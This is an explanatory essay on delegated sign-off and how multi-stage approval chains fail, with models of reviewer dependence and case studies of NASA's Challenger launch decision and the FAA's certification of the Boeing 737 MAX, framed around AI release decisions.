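# Delegated sign-off: how approval chains that rely on subordinates' screening fail, and how they work in AI deployment decisions

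## How approval chains work and how much each stage adds

An approval chain is a sequence of reviewers who must each approve a proposal before it takes effect. Space agencies use them to clear launches, regulators to certify aircraft, governments to buy equipment, and banks and insurers to process paperwork in large volumes. AI companies use them for the release decision, which is whether to make an AI model available to the public or for use inside the company. The chain ends with the sign-off, the formal approval by someone with the authority to give it. That person usually outranks the other reviewers, has less time than any of them, and knows the proposal mainly from their checks and summaries, which can leave things out.

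Reliance of this kind is normal and mostly harmless. It goes wrong when everyone in the chain counts on somebody else to have looked.

### What a signature can mean

A release decision might have three stages. A tester runs a new model through several thousand prompts, reads the outputs and writes a forty-page report. The head of safety reads the report and summarizes it in one page with a recommendation. An executive reads the page and signs, and the file then holds three approvals that look alike.

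The tester's signature means that the tester examined the model, while the executive's means that the executive trusts the person who did. The head of safety's could mean either, depending on whether she opened any of the outputs. At its weakest, a signature means only that the procedure was followed, so that the tests ran, the report exists and the checklist is complete. A careful compliance officer could truthfully confirm all of that about a model that nobody should release.

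Screening means examining the underlying material and deciding what goes up to the next stage, and in what form. In the example, whoever cut forty pages to one did the screening, and so decided what the executive could object to. Delegated sign-off is approval given either by a deputy or by a superior who relies on a subordinate's screening instead of examining the material. The executive gave the second kind.

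Managers usually have to rely on their subordinates' screening, and there is nothing improper about that. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of fifty approvals a week uses a full working day, and ten minutes is not enough to examine anything complicated. More time would not always help, since the manager may not know what a worrying test result looks like.

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, put this problem of knowledge at the centre of their account of how organisations divide up decisions. They split a decision into four steps:

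- initiation, in which someone works up a proposal;
- ratification, in which someone chooses whether to accept a proposal that others have prepared;
- implementation, in which someone carries it out;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how the people involved performed and rewards them accordingly.

The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen group as "decision management". They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They argue that when the people who run organisations do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive give management and control to different people. Auditors apply the same rule on a small scale when they recommend that the employee who sends out the bills should not receive or record the payments.

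Complex organisations delegate proposals to the people with the relevant knowledge because that knowledge is spread among many people and hard to transfer. Fama and Jensen acknowledge that the knowledge needed to judge proposals is scattered too, so ratification also moves down the hierarchy, and the people at the top end up ratifying what others below them have already ratified. They expected company boards to partly remedy this by using more than one source. A board should hear from several top managers about one another's proposals, seek information from the levels below them, and protect its informants by making sure that no manager on the board loses a job without the board's consent.

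Fama and Jensen base their argument on the kinds of organisation that exist and last. They do not measure how many bad proposals a ratifier stops. An organisation can fully separate management from control on paper even if the ratifier has no idea what is in the file.

### Why an uninformed superior signs

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, whoever has the better information has real authority.

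In the model, a subordinate searches for a project to propose, and a superior chooses how much effort to put into studying the options herself. The best project for the superior is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Doing nothing is worth zero, and at least one of the other options is a disaster. If the superior has learned nothing, she signs what the subordinate recommends, because signing gives her αB on average, refusing gives her zero, and picking something else blindly risks disaster. She signs even when α is low and she knows that the subordinate had his own interests in mind.

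The executive could study the options herself, but that takes time, and she gains less from it when her subordinate is better. In the model, if the subordinate finds a project to recommend with probability e, becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B to her before subtracting her effort. If B is 100 and the subordinate shares 60% of her interests (α = 0.6) and finds a project 80% of the time (e = 0.8), reading the file herself is worth 52. With a subordinate at 95% on both counts, it is worth less than 10. An executive who has received sound one-page summaries for five years therefore has good reason to stop opening the forty-page reports, but once she stops, nobody checks the summaries.

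Real authority also moves further down the chain when superiors have too many people to supervise, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors would all have to agree before any of them could intervene. Aghion and Tirole discuss these cases and note that getting involved late is enough by itself. Company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve the finished document if they waited for it to arrive before getting involved.

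In the model, the subordinate also has a motive for leaving things out. If he gives the superior information that makes her own inquiry easier, she is more likely to overrule him. When their interests differ enough, he therefore does better to withhold that information, which he can do while screening.

This result carries over only partly to a review meant to catch dangerous proposals. Aghion and Tirole point out that the superior always signs only under the assumption that the subordinate's favourite is never worse for her than doing nothing. They also point out that if one of the plausible proposals would harm her, and the subordinate can show her facts she can verify, then even an uninformed superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful option. Formal authority then lets her demand proof, which seems the right way to think about a safety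 sign-off.

The other reason is that, in the model, a superior who interferes more discourages her subordinate from looking for good projects, which is an argument for leaving him alone. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong (cheating on taxes, embezzling) and more checking produces better behaviour. Release and launch reviews contain both kinds of work, so the argument about initiative doesn't justify light checking of known hazards.

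### Three independent reviewers

The model explains why people sign without looking, but it does not show how many bad proposals get through as a result. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) is the usual starting point for that question. It treats an organisation as a set of judges who each sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. How the judges are arranged determines how their errors combine.

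The miss rate of a reviewer, or of a whole chain, is the share of bad proposals it lets through. A false rejection occurs when a reviewer or chain stops a proposal that should have passed. An approval chain is what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level accepts it.

If three reviewers each miss 10% of bad proposals and their errors are independent, the chain misses only 0.1% of them. A bad proposal gets through only when all three reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1.

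Good proposals also have to pass all three reviewers. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% get through. If a hundred out of a thousand proposals are bad, the chain stops practically all of the bad ones, but also 244 good ones, so about seven in ten refusals are mistakes. People who have dealt with a chain like this a few times will correctly say that it blocks sound work, and they will ask for exceptions.

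The opposite design is what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, where any one of several units can accept a project alone. With the same three people, the error rates are reversed, so 27% of bad proposals get through and only 0.1% of good ones fail. A chain drifts towards this design if a team rejected by one reviewer can ask another. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the analysis to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, asking how large they should be and how much agreement they should require, given that each additional evaluation takes resources. A committee of the same three reviewers that decides by majority would let through 2.8% of bad proposals and stop 2.8% of good ones. For most business decisions that is a much better trade-off than the chain's, though it may not be for a crewed launch.

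The 10% figure is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Most organisations don't know their own figure, because they discover a miss only when a bad proposal does visible damage. They can measure it directly with a seeded-flaw test, in which someone plants known errors in the material under review and counts how many the reviewers catch.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

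The multiplication above is valid only if a flaw that got past one reviewer is no more likely than any other flaw to get past the next. This is rarely true in real chains. A flaw that was hard for the tester to see is probably hard for the head of safety to see too, especially since she is reading the tester's account. The earlier approval also gives her a reason to check less carefully. Dependence is how much one reviewer missing a flaw raises the chance that the next reviewer will miss it too.

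Nuclear engineers had to account for dependence between workers and checkers early, because multiplying small human error rates together quickly makes a power plant look implausibly safe. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, called it "most unusual" for a worker and an equally accurate checker to err independently. They thought complete dependence, where the checker never catches the worker's error, was also unusual, though less so.

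One of their examples shows how a shared input can make errors coincide. A technician has to calibrate three safety settings and has a one in a hundred chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly, which would make all three settings look off. The technician adjusts the first without suspecting anything. When the second also needs adjusting, nine technicians in ten grow suspicious and go back to check the equipment. The tenth carries on and adjusts the third as well. The chance of getting all three wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the three errors were independent, each with a one in a hundred chance, it would be one in a million. Three reviewers who all read the same faulty summary can likewise all make the same mistake.

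A single figure for dependence hides the fact that the same two reviewers can be independent for one kind of error and useless as a pair for another. Income tax provides another example. A tax-preparation firm cannot catch a false but believable list of expenses, so for that error it depends completely on the customer. If the customer also does the sums separately, the firm's arithmetic is an independent check on them. The kind of error also matters when people check their own returns. They are likely to repeat a slip if they add the column the same way again, less likely if they add it from the bottom up, and by the next day they are almost as independent as a second person. But if they misread an ambiguous instruction the first time, they will probably misread it the same way the next day.

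Swain and Guttmann turned this into five levels, each with a formula. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas from the final 1983 handbook on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Let p be a reviewer's miss rate without any influence from earlier stages. The formulas give the reviewer's miss rate for proposals that the previous reviewer missed. The table applies them to the three reviewers with p = 0.1 and the same level of dependence for the second and third. Its last column uses the handbook's matching formulas for success, which here means the chance that a reviewer passes a good proposal that the previous reviewer passed.

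| Dependence | Miss rate after an earlier miss | With p = 0.1 | Bad proposals that pass all three | Good proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 0.1% | 27% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 26% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 23% | 0.5% | 25% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 55% | 3.0% | 19% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

When the three sign-offs depend heavily on one another, about 3% of bad proposals get through, thirty times the rate when the same people review independently.

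The formula for high dependence can be read as describing a reviewer who adopts the previous verdict half the time and examines the proposal afresh the other half. At complete dependence, the reviewer always adopts the previous verdict, as someone does who signs only because they trust the person who examined the proposal. A reviewer who confirms only that the procedure was followed is no more likely to catch a flaw in substance, though they may catch a missing document.

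Out of a thousand bad proposals, the first reviewer stops 900. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second stops 90 of the remaining hundred and the third stops 9 of the remaining ten, so one survives. If their errors are highly dependent, the second stops 45 and the third about 25, so about 30 survive. Reducing that to one by adding reviewers of the same kind would take nine reviewers in total, and they would wrongly stop about 40% of good proposals.

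As dependence rises, fewer good proposals get stuck (last column of the table). Nobody complains, because teams find the process smoother, managers see fewer disputes, and the extra misses go unnoticed until one causes harm.

The formulas behind all of these figures rest on engineering judgement, not measurement. Swain and Guttmann chose the constants to give "believable answers" and called them "interim values". They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint errors look too rare, and an evenly spaced one because it made even low dependence multiply the joint error rate by 25 in their example. The formulas also account only for the step immediately before, so they leave out the possibility that two earlier signatures reassure a reviewer more than one does. Swain and Guttmann had in mind mostly successive tasks by one plant operator, so applying the formulas to office reviewers is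 an analogy.

The nuclear industry still uses the handbook's numbers unchanged after four decades. Yang and Park have begun to test them with student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions in a start-up procedure, they estimated degrees of dependence from about 20% to 100%. The handbook sets "moderate" dependence at 14% and "high" at 50%. These estimates are weak evidence that the handbook is too optimistic. Each rests on one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed, and the eight leave out any pair with no such trial, for which the estimate would have been zero.

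A newer model from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes how the first failure changes the context in which the next person acts. For an approval chain, this is probably more useful than picking one of five levels of dependence. Applying it means identifying what the executive sees, or no longer sees, because the head of safety has already signed.

The old handbook still gives decent rules of thumb for predicting where dependence will be high. Dependence increases when people are similar in status, training and responsibility, and when tasks follow closely in time. When it is unclear which of two levels applies, the handbook's rule is to assume the higher one. Swain and Guttmann also mention that rivalry can make dependence negative, so that one person's error leaves the other more alert. They set this aside as rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant, but an organisation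 could try to produce it deliberately by assigning a reviewer to find fault.

Even independent reviewers can lose the benefit of a second check if each one's miss rate, p, rises because others are also checking. Researchers have examined this possibility in experiments on double-checking. If three independent reviewers have each slackened to a miss rate of 46%, their combined miss rate is about 10%, no better than that of one careful reviewer at 10%.

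### Adding a fast track

When a chain stops 27% of good proposals and delays the rest, people look for ways around it. The two common ones are waivers, which are recorded decisions that a requirement need not be met in a given case, and fast tracks, which let some cases skip, shorten or jump the queue for stages of review. A waiver can do damage even if every stage approves it properly, because the reviewers no longer check whether the proposal meets the requirement. If only the waived requirement would have exposed a certain flaw at one stage, that stage's miss rate for the flaw becomes 100%, and the independent chain's miss rate for it rises from 0.1% to 1%.

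For the fast track, go back to the three independent reviewers and let 5% of cases through after one review. Assume for now that bad proposals are no more common among these than elsewhere. The overall miss rate is then

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.595%,

or about 0.6%, six times what it was. One case in twenty now accounts for 84% of all the misses. Anyone who audited only the normal route would find it working exactly as designed.

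It is probably too optimistic to assume that fast-tracked cases are no worse than ordinary ones. Teams that expect trouble in review have the most to gain from skipping two reviews. Even without bad intent, cases marked urgent are often those where somebody has had to hurry. If 20% of the bad proposals go through the fast track, the overall miss rate is 2.1%, and if half of them do, it is 5%. Urgency can also make the remaining reviewer less careful. If the fast track receives only a proportional 5% of the bad proposals, but haste raises that reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 30%, the overall miss rate is 1.6%.

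In a chain with high dependence, the same fast track has little effect. With an even 5% share, the miss rate rises from 3.0% to 3.4%, because the two skipped reviews were adding little. So a manager who reports that the fast track hasn't affected quality may be right, but that result may be better evidence that the full chain's reviews add little than that the shortcut is safe.

Organisations often promise to review a decision properly after it has been carried out. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate goes ahead without prior approval and the superior may reverse the decision later at some cost. She overrules only if the gain from reversing it is greater than that cost, so even an honest review can leave in place a flaw that would have stopped the proposal beforehand.

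## NASA's flight readiness review and the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had recommended against launching in such cold weather. The NASA official at the top of the approval chain never heard about their recommendation, even though the launch had gone through four levels of review.

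### Four levels of review

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes a flight readiness review that began with the contractors and ended at NASA headquarters about two weeks before launch.

| Level | Who reviewed | What they passed on | For Challenger's boosters |
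|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors | Written certification that their part of the shuttle was ready to fly | Joseph Kilminster, Morton Thiokol |
| III | Project managers at NASA's centres | Endorsement that manufacture, assembly and testing were satisfactory, with the contractor's certification | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall Space Flight Center |
| II | The shuttle programme manager, at Johnson Space Center | The endorsements for all parts of the shuttle, for the final review | Arnold Aldrich |
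| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at headquarters | The decision that the mission was ready to fly | Jesse Moore |

Marshall, in Alabama, was responsible for the boosters. Its staff presented their material to a series of internal boards, ending with the centre director's, and then to headquarters. Two days before a launch, a Mission Management Team took over and dealt with anything new.

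For Challenger, every step took place on schedule. Kilminster signed for Thiokol on 9 January, he and Mulloy signed the endorsement on 15 January, and Moore held the final review the same day. The Rogers Commission found no mention of problems with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, in the several inches of paperwork from the chain.

### What the reviewers knew about the O-rings

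Each booster consisted of steel segments that crews connected at the launch site, at what were called "field joints". Two O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint, and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold. But in a 1977 test, high pressure bent the joint open, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against.

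In November 1980, NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, which meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. In 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the backup, and on 17 December they changed the rating to Criticality 1. The joint no longer met a programme rule that such systems must be able to survive a failure, so it needed a waiver. Headquarters granted one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch.

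Officials at the top two levels had therefore approved flying with a seal that had no dependable backup, but they thought they were accepting a smaller risk. Glynn Lunney, Aldrich's predecessor at Level II, told the Rogers Commission that he had expected both seals to work unless the parts fit together badly. Most problem reports at Thiokol and Marshall kept listing the joint as 1R, and Marshall's tracking system still did so five weeks after the accident.

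The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, and nobody raised this at the reviews for the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. In a laboratory test, a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Because of that margin of about 5%, Level I accepted that some erosion would happen. Mulloy's briefings called the erosion "acceptable" and, six months later, "allowable".

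The coldest shuttle launch before the Challenger accident was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints and left black soot behind them. Thiokol's engineers then named low temperature as a factor for the first time, and an 18-page briefing that included this point reached Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office on 12 February. Nine days later, Mulloy presented a chart or two on the O-rings to Level I, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of temperature in them.

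Somebody has to shorten an 18-page briefing on one kind of seal before it reaches the head of a space programme. The House Committee on Science and Technology complained in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) that NASA's managers were getting too much information, with little to show them what was important. But this cut removed the fact that would matter most a year later.

### The launch constraint and its six waivers

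On 25 June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight that had launched in April. This joint attaches the exhaust nozzle to the booster. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.032 inches. The maximum losses predicted in February were 0.070 inches for the primary ring and 0.004 inches for the secondary ring.

Mulloy and a Marshall committee responded in July by imposing a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. The people involved disagreed about what the constraint required. Mulloy said he had to present the evidence at each readiness review and show that it was still within past experience. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, understood it to mean that no launch could go ahead until everyone agreed the problem was under control. The Rogers Commission described a launch constraint as arising from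 a safety issue serious enough to justify not launching.

Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint and did so for six consecutive flights, from 29 July 1985 to 12 January 1986. Primary rings in the nozzle joints eroded again on four of these flights, although the Rogers Commission listed no further damage to a secondary ring.

Challenger was the seventh flight under the constraint. Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear testified that they had waived it again, but there was no record that they had. In December, Thiokol had asked Marshall to close its long-standing O-ring problems, which nobody had fixed. When the Rogers Commission asked Russell why he had requested this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and Wear said they rejected the request, but the staff who ran the tracking system entered the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Wear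 explained that the quality representative, who normally reminded the boards of open problems, therefore did not raise this one.

The constraint concerned the nozzle joint, but Challenger failed at a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he still trusted the erosion predictions for the field joints after the nozzle prediction had been so wrong. He replied that a leak test at too low a pressure had probably missed a faulty ring in the nozzle joint, and that crews already tested the field joints at a higher pressure. That was a real engineering argument, but the higher pressure also blew holes in the protective putty. The field joints had one O-ring problem in the first nine flights, and had problems on more than half of the flights after crews raised the test pressure.

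NASA's rules required project managers (Level III) to report launch constraints to the shuttle program office (Level II). The Rogers Commission found that Marshall Space Flight Center had not reported the O-ring launch constraint to Level II or to NASA headquarters (Level I). A 1983 rule change had also ended most routine reporting of safety problems from Level III to Level II. Jesse Moore, the Level I official, had the formal authority to stop a flight, but Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, in practice determined whether anyone above him would treat the O-rings as a reason to stop.

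Thiokol and Marshall managers did brief headquarters on 19 August 1985, listing all the earlier damage. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and recommended faster work on a solution, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Aldrich, at Level II, was not involved.

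### The evening of 27 January

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard this the afternoon before and started to worry that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal in time. At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, they explained their concern to Marshall in a first teleconference. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office, thought they were recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions. Reinartz later confirmed that it was his decision not to take the matter to Level II.

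A larger teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described the soot from the 53°F flight and compared a cold O-ring to a brick pushed into a crack where a sponge should go. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching either.

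Marshall's managers disputed the evidence. They pointed out that gas had also blown past O-rings on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Boisjoly had seen much worse soot after the cold flight, but he could not quantify his concern when they asked him to. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

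At about 10:30, Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for waiting, using a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed.

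Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. Marshall's managers could have used their authority to demand the usual evidence of safety, but they didn't.

When the line reopened at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept urging Mulloy and Reinartz in person to delay the launch. They told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

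Shortly afterwards, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the booster recovery ships and, briefly, ice on the launch pad, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so there was no violation to waive. As he saw it, Level III had raised the issue and resolved it. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

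### Would telling them have stopped the launch?

The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to higher management. It also found that the waivers had come at the expense of safety, and that no system ensured every level of management considered them.

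A brief summary of the objections might not have conveyed "all the facts." At 5 a.m. on launch day, Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F. Lucas, who was outside the formal launch chain, also saw Kilminster's signed fax recommending the launch. He considered the matter settled and told nobody. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were against launching. Aldrich might well have reacted the same way to the same short account.

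Another warning did reach Aldrich that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told him that it could not assure a safe flight with so much ice on the pad. NASA engineers had calculated that the ice would not hit the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and did not blame the ice for the accident, but it called the decision questionable. Thiokol's original recommendation was much clearer: it opposed the launch and gave a minimum temperature. It probably would have stopped the launch if it had reached Aldrich before Thiokol reversed it.

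The House Committee on Science and Technology put less weight on communication. It concluded that information about the joint had reached all levels of management over several years, and that the main failure was the poor technical judgement of people who knew about the problem and kept flying the shuttle. That conclusion fits the August briefing well, but it fits the temperature problem less well because nobody had explained that problem to headquarters.

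### Normalisation of deviance or a knowing override

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of that judgement, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers and managers find a departure from what the design predicted, study it, and decide that the risk is acceptable. When the next flight returns safely, the departure becomes part of the experience they use to judge the next departure. In her account, people did this while following NASA's rules, and the waivers that looked like misconduct to outsiders were normal procedure. The rival reading is that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers.

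Most of the history from 1981 to mid-1985 supports Vaughan. Officials accepted erosion openly, with calculations, and engineers took part. Boisjoly testified that test results had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions. Mulloy demanded a full history of the damage after the cold flight and imposed the constraint himself, which makes him look less like someone hiding a danger.

People also missed evidence they already had. On the evening before the launch, they compared the temperatures only of flights with O-ring damage and found no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. A graph of all these flights would have given Boisjoly the numbers he lacked.

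Vaughan's account is weaker on whether the rules were followed. Marshall was supposed to report the constraint to Level II but did not, and the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that Reinartz may have broken the readiness-review directive by not telling Moore about the teleconference. It also found that the formal review had followed established procedure. The known breaches were mostly failures to pass information up the chain.

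By the second half of 1985, some engineers no longer accepted the damage as normal. In July, Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a field joint could fail and kill people. In October, Robert Ebeling began a report on the seal work with the word "HELP!" He came to think Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint, but admitted he had not told the right people.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's managers knew that they were overruling their engineers. The Rogers Commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer, although Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. The case against Marshall's managers is weaker because, although they had pushed hard, they could not hear Thiokol's private discussion, and Hardy had said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Nothing in the testimony shows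 that anyone who approved the launch expected the joint to fail. Years of accepting damage to the joint help to explain why they didn't.

### What changed, and what came back

No safety representative had taken part in the teleconference, because nobody had thought to invite one. The Rogers Commission also found that safety staff at Marshall and Kennedy worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. NASA created a safety office at headquarters that reported to the agency's head. The agency also redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and resumed flights in September 1988.

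On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart during its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, compared the accident with Challenger and drew on Vaughan's work. It found that foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and that managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board concluded that the engineers had again been expected to prove the situation was unsafe. It also found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding.

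## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

In American aircraft certification, reviewers have even closer ties to the work they check than NASA's safety staff did, because many of them work for the company that designed the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises these employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. By the time the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, on 8 March 2017, it had handed all the detailed certification plans to Boeing.

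Two MAX aircraft then crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) reacted by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, during certification. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but the FAA engineers responsible for assessing the system did not.

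### Why the FAA delegates

Federal law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons, and for decades the agency did so through individual designees. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company runs a unit that does certification work for the FAA. The engineers in Boeing's unit are Boeing employees who can determine that a system complies with a regulation, a decision an FAA engineer would otherwise make. They therefore judge their own employer's product, much as staff at AI companies do when they test a model before release. A small FAA office supervises the unit and examines any work the FAA has not delegated.

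The FAA delegates certification work to Boeing's engineers partly because of their expertise. After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), says delegation is common among the world's aviation authorities and gives them access to experts they would not otherwise have. An engineer who has spent years on Boeing's flight controls probably understands them better than anyone at the FAA. Fama and Jensen's argument for delegating to the people with the knowledge applies here, except that these people work for the company making the proposal.

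The other reasons are money and staff. According to *Delegated to Boeing*, a news article reposted on a pilots' forum, the FAA attributed the growth of delegation to a lack of funding and resources. But supervising delegated work takes staff too. In 2015, midway through the MAX's certification, an audit by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to oversee ODA companies. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the MAX, and that some engineers in the Boeing oversight office had little experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

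### From 28 plans to all 91

The DOT Office of Inspector General (2020) published a timeline of the certification in June 2020. The FAA and Boeing had divided the work into plans, and The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* gives the timeline's figures for them.

| Date | Certification plans | Plans in Boeing's hands | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 87 | 28 | 32% |
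| Late 2016 | 91 | 79 | 87% |
| March 2017 | 91 | 91 | 100% |

The 79 plans included those for the flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered MCAS (Fierce Electronics, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*).

A regulator can reasonably delegate a rising share of the plans if it keeps most of them at first, studies them, and hands over those that turn out to be routine. But it has to know what is in a plan when it hands it over, and for MCAS the FAA didn't. *Delegated to Boeing* also reports that some FAA technical experts said their managers had pressed them to speed up because the MAX was nine months behind its rival, the Airbus A320neo. These experts had reason to blame their managers, but their recollections fit the figures.

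### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns near the MAX's operating limits, where the aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling requirements. The software lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing presented the MAX to the FAA in May 2012 with 482 slides, and Insurance Journal (2020) reports that two lines in them mentioned MCAS. Boeing described MCAS as a minor modification of an existing system.

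According to the minutes of an internal meeting in June 2013, Boeing decided to keep describing it that way so that the FAA would not ask for more pilot training. Southwest Airlines, a key customer, did not want its 737 pilots to need simulator sessions before flying the MAX. The inspector general cited the meeting as an example of how Boeing presented the system to regulators "in order to meet program goals". The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model behaves similarly, withholding information to avoid being overruled.

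The hazard ratings came next. Engineers rate how serious each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as "minor", with a permitted probability of one in a thousand. It classed a more serious failure of the system as "hazardous", which required one in ten million. To reach that figure, Boeing's assessment included a factor of one in a thousand for the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The failure itself then only had to be rarer than one in ten thousand:

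0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a non-standard approach. The extra factor is legitimate only if the failure is harmless in all other flight conditions, but both crashes began within minutes of an ordinary takeoff. MCAS also used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. It extended MCAS to low speeds, where air flows over the tail more slowly and the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. According to news reports, the stabiliser's movement per activation increased from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

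Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought pilots could overcome. The original limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped the movement after about two seconds, whatever the pilots did, but the new limit allowed it to continue for more than nine. The larger limit made the assumption about pilots far more important than it had been when the FAA first heard of MCAS.

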